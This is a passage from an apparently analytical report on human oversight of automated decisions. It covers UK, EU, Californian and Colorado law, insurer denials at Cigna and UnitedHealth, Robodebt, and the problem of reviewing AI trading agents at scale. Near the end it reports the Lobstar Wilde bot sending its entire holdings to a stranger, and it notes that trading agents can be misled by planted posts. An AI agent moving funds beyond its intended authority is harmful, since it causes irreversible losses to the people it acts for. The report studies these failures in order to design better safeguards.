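- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and the firm should record how the reviewer was involved. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. This standard is stricter than FINRA's suggestions, which a firm could reasonably read as allowing a monthly sample.

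The ICO's reading also affects how much a firm saves through preselection. In the earlier example, the firm saved 16,000 dollars of its advisers' time by reviewing only the 200 riskiest of 1,000 drafts. If the drafts lead to significant decisions and nobody reviews the other 800, those decisions are solely automated under this reading. The firm may still make them, but it must give the 800 clients the statutory safeguards, which will use up some of that saving.

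The review must also come before the firm applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. An arrangement that sends orders at noon unless the adviser objects would probably fail this test on any morning when he doesn't look at them. A review only after a complaint comes too late to make the original decision a human one. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software raises a customer's credit limit automatically, and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO says this lacks meaningful human involvement.

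Under the draft guidance, people who design the system or only enter data don't count as reviewers. That makes sense as a legal test, but it doesn't always reflect what protects the client. Entering the client's planned withdrawal in her record might have helped her more than any review, but it wouldn't make the decision any less automated.

Conversely, a careful adviser who forgot the phone call would still seem to meet the five criteria, because the last one concerns the data and factors on which the decision was based, and the mortgage wasn't among them. The European authorities' phrase "all the relevant data" gives the client a better argument. The ICO describes its list as non-exhaustive, though, so it could ask for more.

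Some automatic trades may fall outside the rules because the software isn't making a decision. The ICO gives the example of a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept and uses a system to apply that rule. Similarly, a program that sells shares whenever a client's holding rises above a limit she agreed with her adviser probably just carries out their decision. But a tool that evaluates her circumstances and chooses the limit is making a decision.

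The guidance isn't final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO expected to publish a final version in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice, which Mondaq doesn't expect to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, so it will carry more weight than guidance. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September, as the ICO (2026) had announced, and kept the same functions.

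Firms need the clarification, as the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Guidance on AI agents will take longer and is due in spring 2027, according to Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026), written for the ICO. The ICO called for evidence on agents in October and, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), cites human approval for high-risk actions as one emerging safeguard.

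### The EU AI Act applies even when a person decides

Under the EU's AI Act, the starting point is what the system is used for, not who made the decision. If the use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), the system's supplier and the firm using it both have duties, even if a person carefully reviews every output.

Article 14 applies mainly to the supplier, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A screen like Citigroup's, which displayed a plausible total when a price was missing, would make the output hard to interpret correctly.

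Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. If the firm controls the input data, it must also make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Neither article requires a person to approve each output or specifies how long a review should take. If a lender gave competent, well-trained staff an impossible workload, it would have to argue that it had still given them the necessary support.

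In finance, the high-risk list includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A supplier can sometimes avoid the high-risk category by showing that its system only does preparatory work for a human decision. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, as credit models do, so a lender's supplier can't use the argument SCHUFA tried under the GDPR.

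The list doesn't include investment advice or trading. Suppose the retirement client asked her bank for a 60,000-dollar loan to pay off the mortgage, instead of withdrawing savings. The model that assessed her creditworthiness would be high-risk, but the tool that proposed moving 80,000 dollars of her savings from bonds into shares would not. One reason is that the Act treats credit as a means of access to essential services. A refusal can prevent someone from getting housing, whereas bad investment advice costs the client money without denying her a service, though the loss could leave her unable to pay off her mortgage.

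Like any company that supplies or uses AI, the advice firm must still take measures to help its staff understand it, whatever the level of risk. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the EU softened this duty in July 2026. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. An authority will now assess what companies did instead of what their staff learned.

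The same amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply to uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* names creditworthiness assessment among the affected uses and explains that the technical standards, the procedures for assessing compliance and the European Commission's guidelines weren't ready.

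Some credit models will remain exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. Under Article 111, those duties cover a system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amending law clarified which systems qualify for this grace period. A lender could therefore have a reason to keep an old model that is harder to oversee, because significantly redesigning it would trigger Articles 14 and 26.

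Until December 2027, credit applicants in the EU depend mainly on the GDPR for these protections. Once the new rules apply, someone seriously and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output will be able to ask the firm to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right will apply even if a person made the decision, so a lender will gain less by claiming that its staff reviewed the score.

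| Statute | Trigger | Who must review | The person's rights | Does it reach the retirement account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers the relevant data | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and contest the decision, and an explanation of the logic | Possibly, if the adviser's approval is a token one. The case is stronger if the firm trades without asking her. This is an inference from SCHUFA. |
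| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Under the ICO's draft, a trained person with authority, for every decision and before it takes effect | Information, representations, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Probably, if the firm has standing permission to trade and the adviser doesn't really assess the draft |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from 2 December 2027 | A high-risk use, such as assessing creditworthiness or pricing life and health insurance | People with competence, training, authority and support, though not necessarily for each output | An explanation of the system's role in a decision with serious adverse effects | No. Only the general duty to support staff's understanding of AI applies. |

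## How do health care, employment and public services word the requirement?

The EU's AI Act leaves the choice of reviewer largely to the firm, and its rules on human oversight won't cover investment advice. Rules in other sectors are more specific. In California, only a licensed clinician may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Colorado will soon give people a second review after software has contributed to a decision against them. The scholar Ben Green proposes a stricter rule for public agencies, requiring them to prove that human oversight works before they rely on it.

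### California reserves medical denials for clinicians

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it, and California's SB 1120 governs the use of AI in these decisions. Insurers may use AI to help with the review, but not to decide whether a treatment is necessary (Tobey, Birrane and Kopans, 2024, *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*). The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*.

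A licensed clinician who is competent to evaluate the medical issue has to make the decision. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) emphasises that each patient must get an individual decision. The clinician has to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. The tool must also use information about the patient, not just data about a group.

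SB 1120 bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, but does not stop it from approving care. The law reserves clinicians' time for refusals because a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

A health plan that wilfully breaks these rules commits a crime, according to the bill's digest (California Legislature, 2025). None of the securities regulators' texts on AI makes wilful violations a crime.

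A financial version of SB 1120 would let only a licensed adviser decide that an investment is suitable, after considering the client's aims, means and tolerance for risk. Canada's regulators have come close to this, but only in guidance. Hong Kong's securities regulator wants a person to check AI-written advice before the client sees it, but mainly for factual accuracy. SB 1120 is a more useful model because it lists what the reviewer must consider.

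### Cigna's denials already had a doctor's signature

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx at the health insurer Cigna. An algorithm flagged claims for tests or procedures that Cigna didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis, and the company's doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50.

Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute on each claim.

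Cigna defended the process in a statement to a television programme carried by OPB, saying that automation let it pay claims quickly and gave its doctors time for more complex reviews. That is reasonable if a denial depends only on whether two codes match, because software can compare codes as well as a doctor can. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and the patient may wrongly believe that somebody considered her case.

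A licence makes it more likely that the reviewer can recognise an unusual case, and it gives him professional duties that his employer can't waive. A doctor who signs false statements can lose the right to practise anywhere, which is a good reason to refuse to sign them.

The requirement doesn't give the reviewer time or make him open the file, and his employer can still reward speed. A ProPublica article reprinted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes a monthly dashboard on which more than 70 Cigna doctors could compare how many cases each had handled. Three former medical directors said the dashboard sent the message that Cigna valued speed. Cigna told ProPublica that it expected thorough and objective reviews and didn't allow its doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation.

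SB 1120 would make batch denials for lack of medical necessity hard to defend, because a doctor who never opens a file can't have considered the patient's history. But the law sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would need the system's record of which files the doctor opened and for how long.

Most investment advisers already need a licence or registration, so copying SB 1120's licence requirement would change little. Copying its list of things to consider could help the client with the mortgage, if the list covered recent conversations as well as her record.

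### UnitedHealth and the 1% target

Reviewers with the right licence and enough time can still have little freedom to disagree. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, families accuse the insurer of ending care based on predictions from a program called nH Predict. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, the program compared each patient with a database of about six million others and predicted how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, who was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle, got about 19 days of rehabilitation before the insurer stopped paying. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

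The UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the program set a 2023 target to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, according to the newsletter's account of internal documents. Staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average stay, staff could have given one patient ten extra days only by cutting about ten days in total from other patients' stays.

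UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict guides its staff and doesn't make coverage decisions. Even if that's true, it doesn't help patients if the staff have to agree with the program. An adviser whose firm disciplined him for departing more than 1% from the tool's recommendation would have no real choice about the 80% in shares either.

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the families can argue that the company broke its promise by leaving the decisions to software. According to the newsletter, the case is still in progress, as are related suits against Humana and Cigna. The allegations are so far unproven. An investment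 firm that promises in its contracts to have an adviser review every recommendation could face a similar claim, even if no regulator requires the review.

The case also shows the limits of appeals. According to the complaint, about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, 180 of them successful, and the other 99,800 denials would go unchallenged. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the program's overall error rate may be lower than 90%. But if 5% of the unchallenged denials were wrong, 4,990 patients would wrongly lose care, compared with the 180 who win their appeals.

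Appeals are more common across Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public insurance programme for older people. The newsletter reports that these insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, leaving about 2.8 million unappealed. They won more than 80% of the appeals.

### Colorado gives people a second review

Colorado has chosen to rely on appeals. Its law on automated decisions, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. The new law drops the earlier one's requirements that firms assess their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains.

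The new law covers decisions about employment, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. If software materially influences a decision that denies someone an opportunity or service, or offers it on much worse terms, the firm must tell the person within 30 days. That person can then ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and for a "meaningful human review".

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines that phrase in more detail than most laws. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the work, consider the available and relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, and the main factors behind it.

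"Primary evidence" is the most useful part of the definition. If a program has ranked a job applicant 60th out of 87, the reviewer has to go back to her CV and references instead of checking whether her score put her 60th. For an adviser, the equivalent would be his notes of the phone call. The definition doesn't mention time, but an employer that allowed one minute per appeal would struggle to show that its reviewer had considered any evidence.

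The firm has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), relevant factors include the possible harm to the person, the cost of the review and whether qualified staff are available. A firm must support any refusal with specific evidence. Without that requirement, firms could easily have used the exception to refuse almost any review, because reviews nearly always add to their costs.

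Under the proposed rules, the reviewer should not, where feasible, be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. This addresses a weakness seen at Two Sigma, where some of the people best placed to notice unauthorised changes probably reported to the man making them. An October draft also presumed that a tool had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen the tool's output and the decision matched it. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives the example of a manager who interviews every candidate for promotion and reads their files, but also sees their scores.

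The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at a hearing on 26 October disagreed about whether to judge if a review was meaningful by its quality and independence or by whether it changed the outcome. Quality is the better test for a single case, since a good reviewer will uphold a correct decision. NetChoice, a technology trade association, objected that too much compulsory human involvement could bring back the inconsistency that automated tools reduce. The European experiment with bankers and recruiters, who often overrode the AI in the wrong cases, gives that objection some support.

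The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later because the AI company xAI is challenging it in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the law. The attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so a job applicant whose review was a sham can't sue under it.

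### A law that rewards early review and one that doesn't

California has its own rules on automated decisions under its consumer privacy law, and businesses must comply with them from the same day. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different.

California's rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A business can avoid them if someone who knows how to interpret the output considers it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise, people can opt out of most uses of the technology and appeal through a process that includes meaningful human review, as National Law Review reports.

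Colorado has no such exception. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) says the law applies even if a person reviews every output, as long as the output carries more than trivial weight in the decision. An employer that ranks CVs with software and has a recruiter read them all could therefore be covered by Colorado's rules but not California's.

California's approach gives employers a reason to review carefully before a decision, when review can do the most good. It also gives them a reason to fake the review, a problem that European data protection authorities try to counter by disregarding token involvement. Colorado's approach removes both incentives because an early review, whether real or faked, doesn't exempt a firm from any duties.

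Neither law would help the retirement client much. California's privacy law exempts much of the customer data that financial institutions hold. Colorado's law covers a "financial or lending service". The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) defined that term as credit, money transfers, bank accounts and similar services, without mentioning investment advice. The adopted rules add loan servicing and debt collection. The statute also excludes "differentiated product recommendations" from the decisions it covers.

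A more basic problem than the definitions is that a right of appeal depends on people knowing that something bad has happened to them. A rejected job applicant or borrower knows at once. The retirement client received a polite letter and a new portfolio, so there would be no refusal for her to challenge under the law.

### Robodebt took the people out

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed a human check that had worked reasonably well. The government's welfare agency compared benefit payments with tax records to find people who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave annual income. From 2015, the scheme increasingly relied on dividing that income evenly across the year to estimate fortnightly earnings.

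Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging would assign 1,000 dollars of income to each of the year's 26 fortnights. The software would therefore calculate that she had 13,000 dollars of unreported income while on benefits and owed money.

Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under the new scheme, recipients had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the agency could keep the averaged figure. The number of these interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

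In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on this kind of averaging was unlawful. The judge in a later class action found that the government had wrongly claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation.

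Keeping Robodebt's staff would have helped only if they had still had to find out what people earned each fortnight. A reviewer told to check that the software had divided by 26 correctly would have approved the debt, because the division was correct even though the method was wrong. The adviser who checks a letter against an incomplete record is in much the same position, except that he already knows the missing fact and Robodebt's staff would have had to ask for it.

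### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Many governments respond to this sort of failure by requiring a person to oversee the software. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some emphasise that officials may depart from its advice, and others require the official's involvement to be meaningful.

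Green argues that all of these requirements protect the public only if officials can tell good outputs from bad ones and override mainly the bad ones. The research he reviews suggests that officials can't do this reliably, and that explaining the algorithm to them doesn't solve the problem.

If he is right, the policies do harm as well as failing to help. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can answer critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, instead of showing that the algorithm is good enough. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official.

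In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing although the vendor kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations and ruled that the score may not determine the sentence. Those conditions protect defendants only if judges who have read the warnings can work out how much weight a secret score deserves.

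Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and show with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. Robodebt would probably have failed at the first step, because the agency would have had to explain how an annual income figure could prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

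The best reply to Green is that he uses the wrong standard for comparison, because people who work without algorithms also make many mistakes. If a tool and a mediocre reviewer together make fewer mistakes than the officials they would replace, a rule that first requires proof of good oversight leaves the public with the worse system in the meantime. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI did clearly better than people alone, which supports this reply.

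Evidence from before launch can also mislead, because officials in a trial know that someone is watching them and haven't yet approved thousands of sound outputs in a row. A review that passes the trial might be much weaker a year later.

The first objection changes what the agency should have to prove, but the agency still needs proof. It could run the tool on a small share of cases, compare the results with its existing process, and expand its use only if the public does better. It would have to keep measuring results afterwards, which also answers the second objection. Green's argument does rule out the common practice of naming a reviewer and treating the problem as solved.

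### Which designs would suit investment decisions?

| Design | Example | What it adds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named professional | SB 1120 | Expertise, and someone with a licence to lose | The professional signs without opening the file. |
| Right of appeal | Colorado's law | A second look for people who ask | Few people ask, or they don't know that anything is wrong. |
| Prior proof | Green's proposal | Evidence before anyone relies on the review | Performance gets worse after the trial. |
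| Ban on full automation | Article 22 of the GDPR, with exceptions | A person in every significant decision | The person's involvement is a formality. |

Requiring review by a named professional suits advice better than trading. An adviser can take a day to look at his notes before giving advice about a retirement account. An algorithm that splits an order into hundreds of pieces trades too quickly for anyone to review each one, so a qualified person could approve only the algorithm's limits.

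For investment accounts, requiring an adviser's approval for large changes in risk in either direction, such as a shift of 20 percentage points of the account, would work better than copying SB 1120's one-way ban. Under a one-way ban, software could reduce the risk in an account by itself but would need an adviser's approval to increase it. That would have held back the move from 40% to 80% in shares, but it would still let the software make cautious trades that can do damage. For example, if the tool moved a 30-year-old client out of shares after a 30% fall, she would miss any recovery.

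Appeals are a weaker remedy for investors because prices change while the firm reconsiders. The retirement client's reallocation put an extra $80,000 into shares. If share prices fell 10% in the 30 days before she received a notice, reversing the trades would leave her $8,000 worse off unless the firm paid the difference.

They could also be unfair to the firm. A rejected borrower has no reason to wait before appealing, but an investor could see how the market moved and complain only if she had lost money. The reviewer would have to judge the advice by what the firm knew on the day it gave it, which for this client would include the phone call. The firm would also have to tell clients about large changes, not just refusals, or people like her would never know they had anything to appeal.

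A complete ban on automation is harder to justify for investments than for health care or public services because investors can consent. Patients don't agree to a denial of care, and nobody agreed to a Robodebt notice. But some investors knowingly choose a cheap service that trades without an adviser, and banning it might leave people with small accounts without any advice. Investors' consent means less if they don't know what the tool leaves out, so the firm should have to tell them before they give standing permission to trade.

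The requirement to prove before launch that human review works probably transfers best to finance. An investment firm chooses when to launch its tool, and no client loses an essential service if it waits another three months. Firms already test models before using them, so they could test their reviewers at the same time, giving them the same information they will have in practice. Green's public vote makes little sense for a private company, but a financial regulator could examine the evidence instead. The regulator should be able to refuse approval, because a firm that has already paid for the tool has a strong reason to find its own evidence convincing.

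## Can people still review decisions when AI agents make thousands of them?

A reviewer who spends four minutes on each action and works seven hours a day can check 105 actions a day. If a firm's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, it needs about 95 reviewers to check them all. It would need about 238 for the ten-minute review in the earlier examples, which left time to read the call notes, and six for a fifteen-second glance at each action.

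These figures apply only if the work arrives evenly. Suppose half of the actions, 5,000, are orders that the agents produce in the first hour of trading. Ninety-five people can review 1,425 orders an hour, so the last order would wait about two and a half hours for approval, and prices could have moved a long way by then.

If ten minutes of an adviser's time costs 20 dollars, a four-minute review costs 8 dollars, and reviewing 10,000 actions a day costs 80,000 dollars. Eight dollars is very little to check a 200,000-dollar move but a lot for a 50-dollar adjustment. The firm might double its agents' output just by buying more computing power, but it would then need another 95 reviewers. The work would also be dull, because if 0.5% of the actions are defective, each reviewer would find a defect only about once every two days.

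### Problems that more reviewers don't solve

Some actions are useful only if they happen quickly. If an agent is meant to hedge a position when prices jump, a four-minute wait for approval can make the hedge too late to help, no matter how many reviewers the firm has.

A decision can also be material even when each of its steps looks minor. Suppose an agent raises the share of the retirement account held in stocks from 40% to 80%, one percentage point a day. Each step is a 2,000-dollar purchase, and the firm requires approval only above 5,000 dollars. No reviewer sees any of the 40 purchases, although together they move another 80,000 dollars into stocks.

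Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 99% of the time, it finishes only about 82% of such tasks without a mistake (0.99²⁰). This assumes that errors are independent and that later steps don't correct earlier ones.

The finished output may show no sign of the mistake. Suppose the adviser did write down the phone call about the mortgage, and an agent begins by summarising the call notes. If the summary leaves out the mortgage, the agent's choice of funds and its letter to the client will both match the summary. To find the error, a reviewer would have to compare the summary with the notes. Checking all 20 steps at four minutes each would take 80 minutes, so the reviewer could check only five tasks a day.

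The fault may lie outside the firm. Finder, a comparison website that earns money from some of the companies it covers, cites an academic review that found trading agents are vulnerable to manipulated data. An agent that reads social media might buy a share because of a planted post, and the reviewer would see an ordinary order with a plausible reason.

### What firms told the Bank of England

The Bank of England heard some of these concerns at three roundtables in late 2025, one with smaller and UK-focused banks, one with the largest global banks and one with insurers. According to the summary it published in February 2026, participants said that AI agents challenged the concept of a human in the loop. Several suggested more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails for the behaviour of the whole system.

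Several also thought traditional model validation, in which firms try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, would be unsustainable in its current form as agents spread. If firms can neither check each output nor understand the model, they have to rely on observing results. This works better for payments than for investment advice, where mistakes can stay hidden for years.

The Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of regulators, financial firms, technology companies and academics, discussed the same problem on 9 February 2026. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members noted that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and use AI in market-facing work. One member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would need to monitor a system's individual components in real time, rather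 than its outputs. In the retirement example, that could mean checking the summary of the call notes before the agent uses it.

These are participants' views, not policy, and the minutes include a warning that they don't represent the Bank, the FCA or the members' employers. Firms also have a financial interest in the question, since they would save the cost of the reviewers. They are still well placed to know where their own checks are under strain. Neither document gives figures on how many agent errors reviewers miss.

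### What firms can do instead, and what they give up

A firm could require approval only for actions above a certain value or level of risk. If 300 of the 10,000 daily actions exceed 25,000 dollars, three people can review them, and the other 9,700 go ahead without review. Suppose 0.5% of those are wrong and each mistake costs a client 200 dollars. Clients then lose about 9,700 dollars a day, far less than the 80,000 dollars it would cost to review everything. But a client with modest savings may never reach the threshold, so nobody would review what the agents do for her. A threshold based on a percentage of her account would be fairer to her. Applying it to the total change over several weeks would also catch the 40 small purchases.

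Checking a sample of actions afterwards usually catches common faults but misses rare ones. Two people can check a random 200 of the 10,000 actions. If a fault affects one action in a hundred, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one example. If it affects one in a thousand, the chance is 18%. By the time of the check, the fault has already affected some clients, but finding it can protect others.

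Hard limits block actions before they happen and don't depend on anyone paying attention. A firm might stop an agent from buying funds outside an approved list, spending more than $5,000 on one order or changing a client's record. But these limits stop only what someone thought to forbid, and they also block some sensible actions. The firm also needs a limit on total spending, because 10,000 orders of $5,000 each come to $50 million.

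The limit also has to be built into the system that carries out the action, not just given to the agent as an instruction. Finder's *What happens to your money* describes Lobstar Wilde, a bot that an OpenAI employee built in February 2026, gave 50,000 dollars and told to "make no mistakes". Within three days of going live, it sent a stranger its entire holdings, which it reported were worth about 250,000 dollars, instead of a small tip in cryptocurrency. A transfer limit of 500 dollars would have prevented almost all of the loss.

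A delay gives people time to step in. If the firm holds every order overnight, an adviser or client can cancel it in the morning. A day's delay rarely matters much for a retirement account, but a hedge might be worthless by then. A delay also achieves nothing if nobody looks at the orders. Making actions reversible is better still, but this isn't always possible. A firm can restore an edited client record exactly, but it can't exactly undo a share purchase once prices have moved.

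A second AI system could check all 10,000 actions. Suppose it flags 90% of the 50 defective ones and 2% of the sound ones. Two or three people could review the resulting 244 flagged actions, 45 of which would be defective. Nearly one in five flags would be correct, so reviewers would have more reason to stay alert than if they were looking for one defect in 200 actions. However, the second check would not be independent, because two systems that read the same incomplete record will both miss the mortgage. The firm would also have to validate another model.

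Some retail investors already use AI agents. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes a man who runs several from his laptop. One looks for promising investments, and another checks his open positions each day before the market closes.

The last resort is a switch that shuts the agents down. Members of the AI Consortium pointed out that this could itself cause harm, for example if shutting off one system also impeded payments across the financial system. It could also harm a single client, whose mortgage payment may not go out if the agent has sold her bonds but not yet transferred the money. The firm therefore needs to decide in advance which tasks should stop at once, which should finish and who will take over the rest. Taking over may be difficult, because some firms at the roundtables expected switching AI providers to become harder once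 agents were part of their core processes.

A switch also depends on how quickly someone presses it. Citigroup's trader took 14 minutes to cancel the mistaken order. Some Consortium members suggested predefined circuit breakers for higher-risk uses, which could stop a system automatically when, say, its losses passed a set amount. Others noted that agents may act so quickly that it is hard for even circuit breakers to keep up.

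### Trading algorithms as a precedent

Stock markets faced this problem long before AI agents, because trading algorithms place orders in fractions of a second. Regulators in the US and the EU require automatic limits and hold people responsible for setting and supervising those limits, but they don't require a person to approve each order.

In the US, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers direct access to one. A broker's systems must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker generally must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so it can't leave them to a customer whose software sends the orders. It must also review the checks regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

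The EU's rules are more detailed. Investment firms that use trading algorithms must limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages an algorithm can send. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. They must also be able to cancel all of the firm's outstanding orders at once, using what the rules call a "kill functionality". If a limit blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, a designated person must authorise it, so people still review the exceptions.

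Rules like these don't guarantee that a firm's controls work. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital made about four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. At that average rate, it made about 355,000 trades in the four minutes that the reviewer in the opening example spends on one item. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls under Rule 15c3-5.

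In comparing AI with algorithmic trading, some AI Consortium members questioned whether AI creates new risks in markets, while others noted that traditional systems are deterministic and AI is not. A firm can replay a day's prices through a conventional algorithm and expect the same orders each time. A language model might produce different orders from the same prices, so passing a test once is weaker evidence that it will work as intended next time.

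A bigger difference for investors is that an order shows its price and size but not whether it suits the client. An 80,000-dollar purchase of a well-known share fund at the market price could pass every one of these controls, whatever the client needed the money for. So although algorithmic trading is a good precedent for deciding how to carry out an order, it is a poor one for deciding what a client should own.

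### When the client is the reviewer

Some retail brokers now let clients hand trading to an AI agent, with the client as the only person who might approve a trade. Her big advantage over an adviser as a reviewer is that she knows her own finances, such as her mortgage. But she may know little about investing, and nobody has trained her to spot an agent's mistakes.

In May 2026, Robinhood, a US broker that serves customers mainly through an app, began letting them connect outside agents such as Claude or ChatGPT. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that in late September the broker also began offering ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Customers choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model and type instructions such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock".

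Robinhood's approval settings have changed since the product launched in May. At launch, Robinhood (2026) described manual approvals as an option customers could turn on, and Roberts described the September product in similar terms. By the end of October, Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, described approvals as on by default. Finder reported in mid-November that this default applied only to the ready-made agents. Robinhood was still introducing approvals for outside agents, and some customers didn't have them yet.

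Customers can also give up the approval step. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent can trade without a customer's confirmation if the customer has asked it to act without approval. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists a tool that lets an outside agent simulate an order and receive any warnings before placing it. The warnings seem to go to the agent first, so the customer may depend on the agent she is supervising to pass them on.

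Other companies ask clients to approve something broader than a trade. The table follows Robinhood's own pages, Finder's comparison of the companies' terms and Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*

| Product | What the client approves | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, ready-made agents | Each trade, unless she chooses otherwise | A separate account for the agent |
| Robinhood, outside agents | Each trade, if she has the feature and uses it | A separate account, a notification of every trade and a way to disconnect the agent |
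| Public's Agents | Each agent, before it starts | The agent works only inside Public's own system |
| SoFi's Composer | The trading rules, in advance | She can test the rules on past prices |
| Coinbase for Agents | Limits on capital, types of asset and trade size | A separate sub-account |

Approving a rule in advance takes much less time, but the client has to foresee what the rule will do. A client who approves "Buy 100 dollars' worth whenever this share falls 2% in a day" might not expect the agent to put 3,000 dollars into a company whose share price keeps dropping. The agent would do that if the share fell by that much on 30 days.

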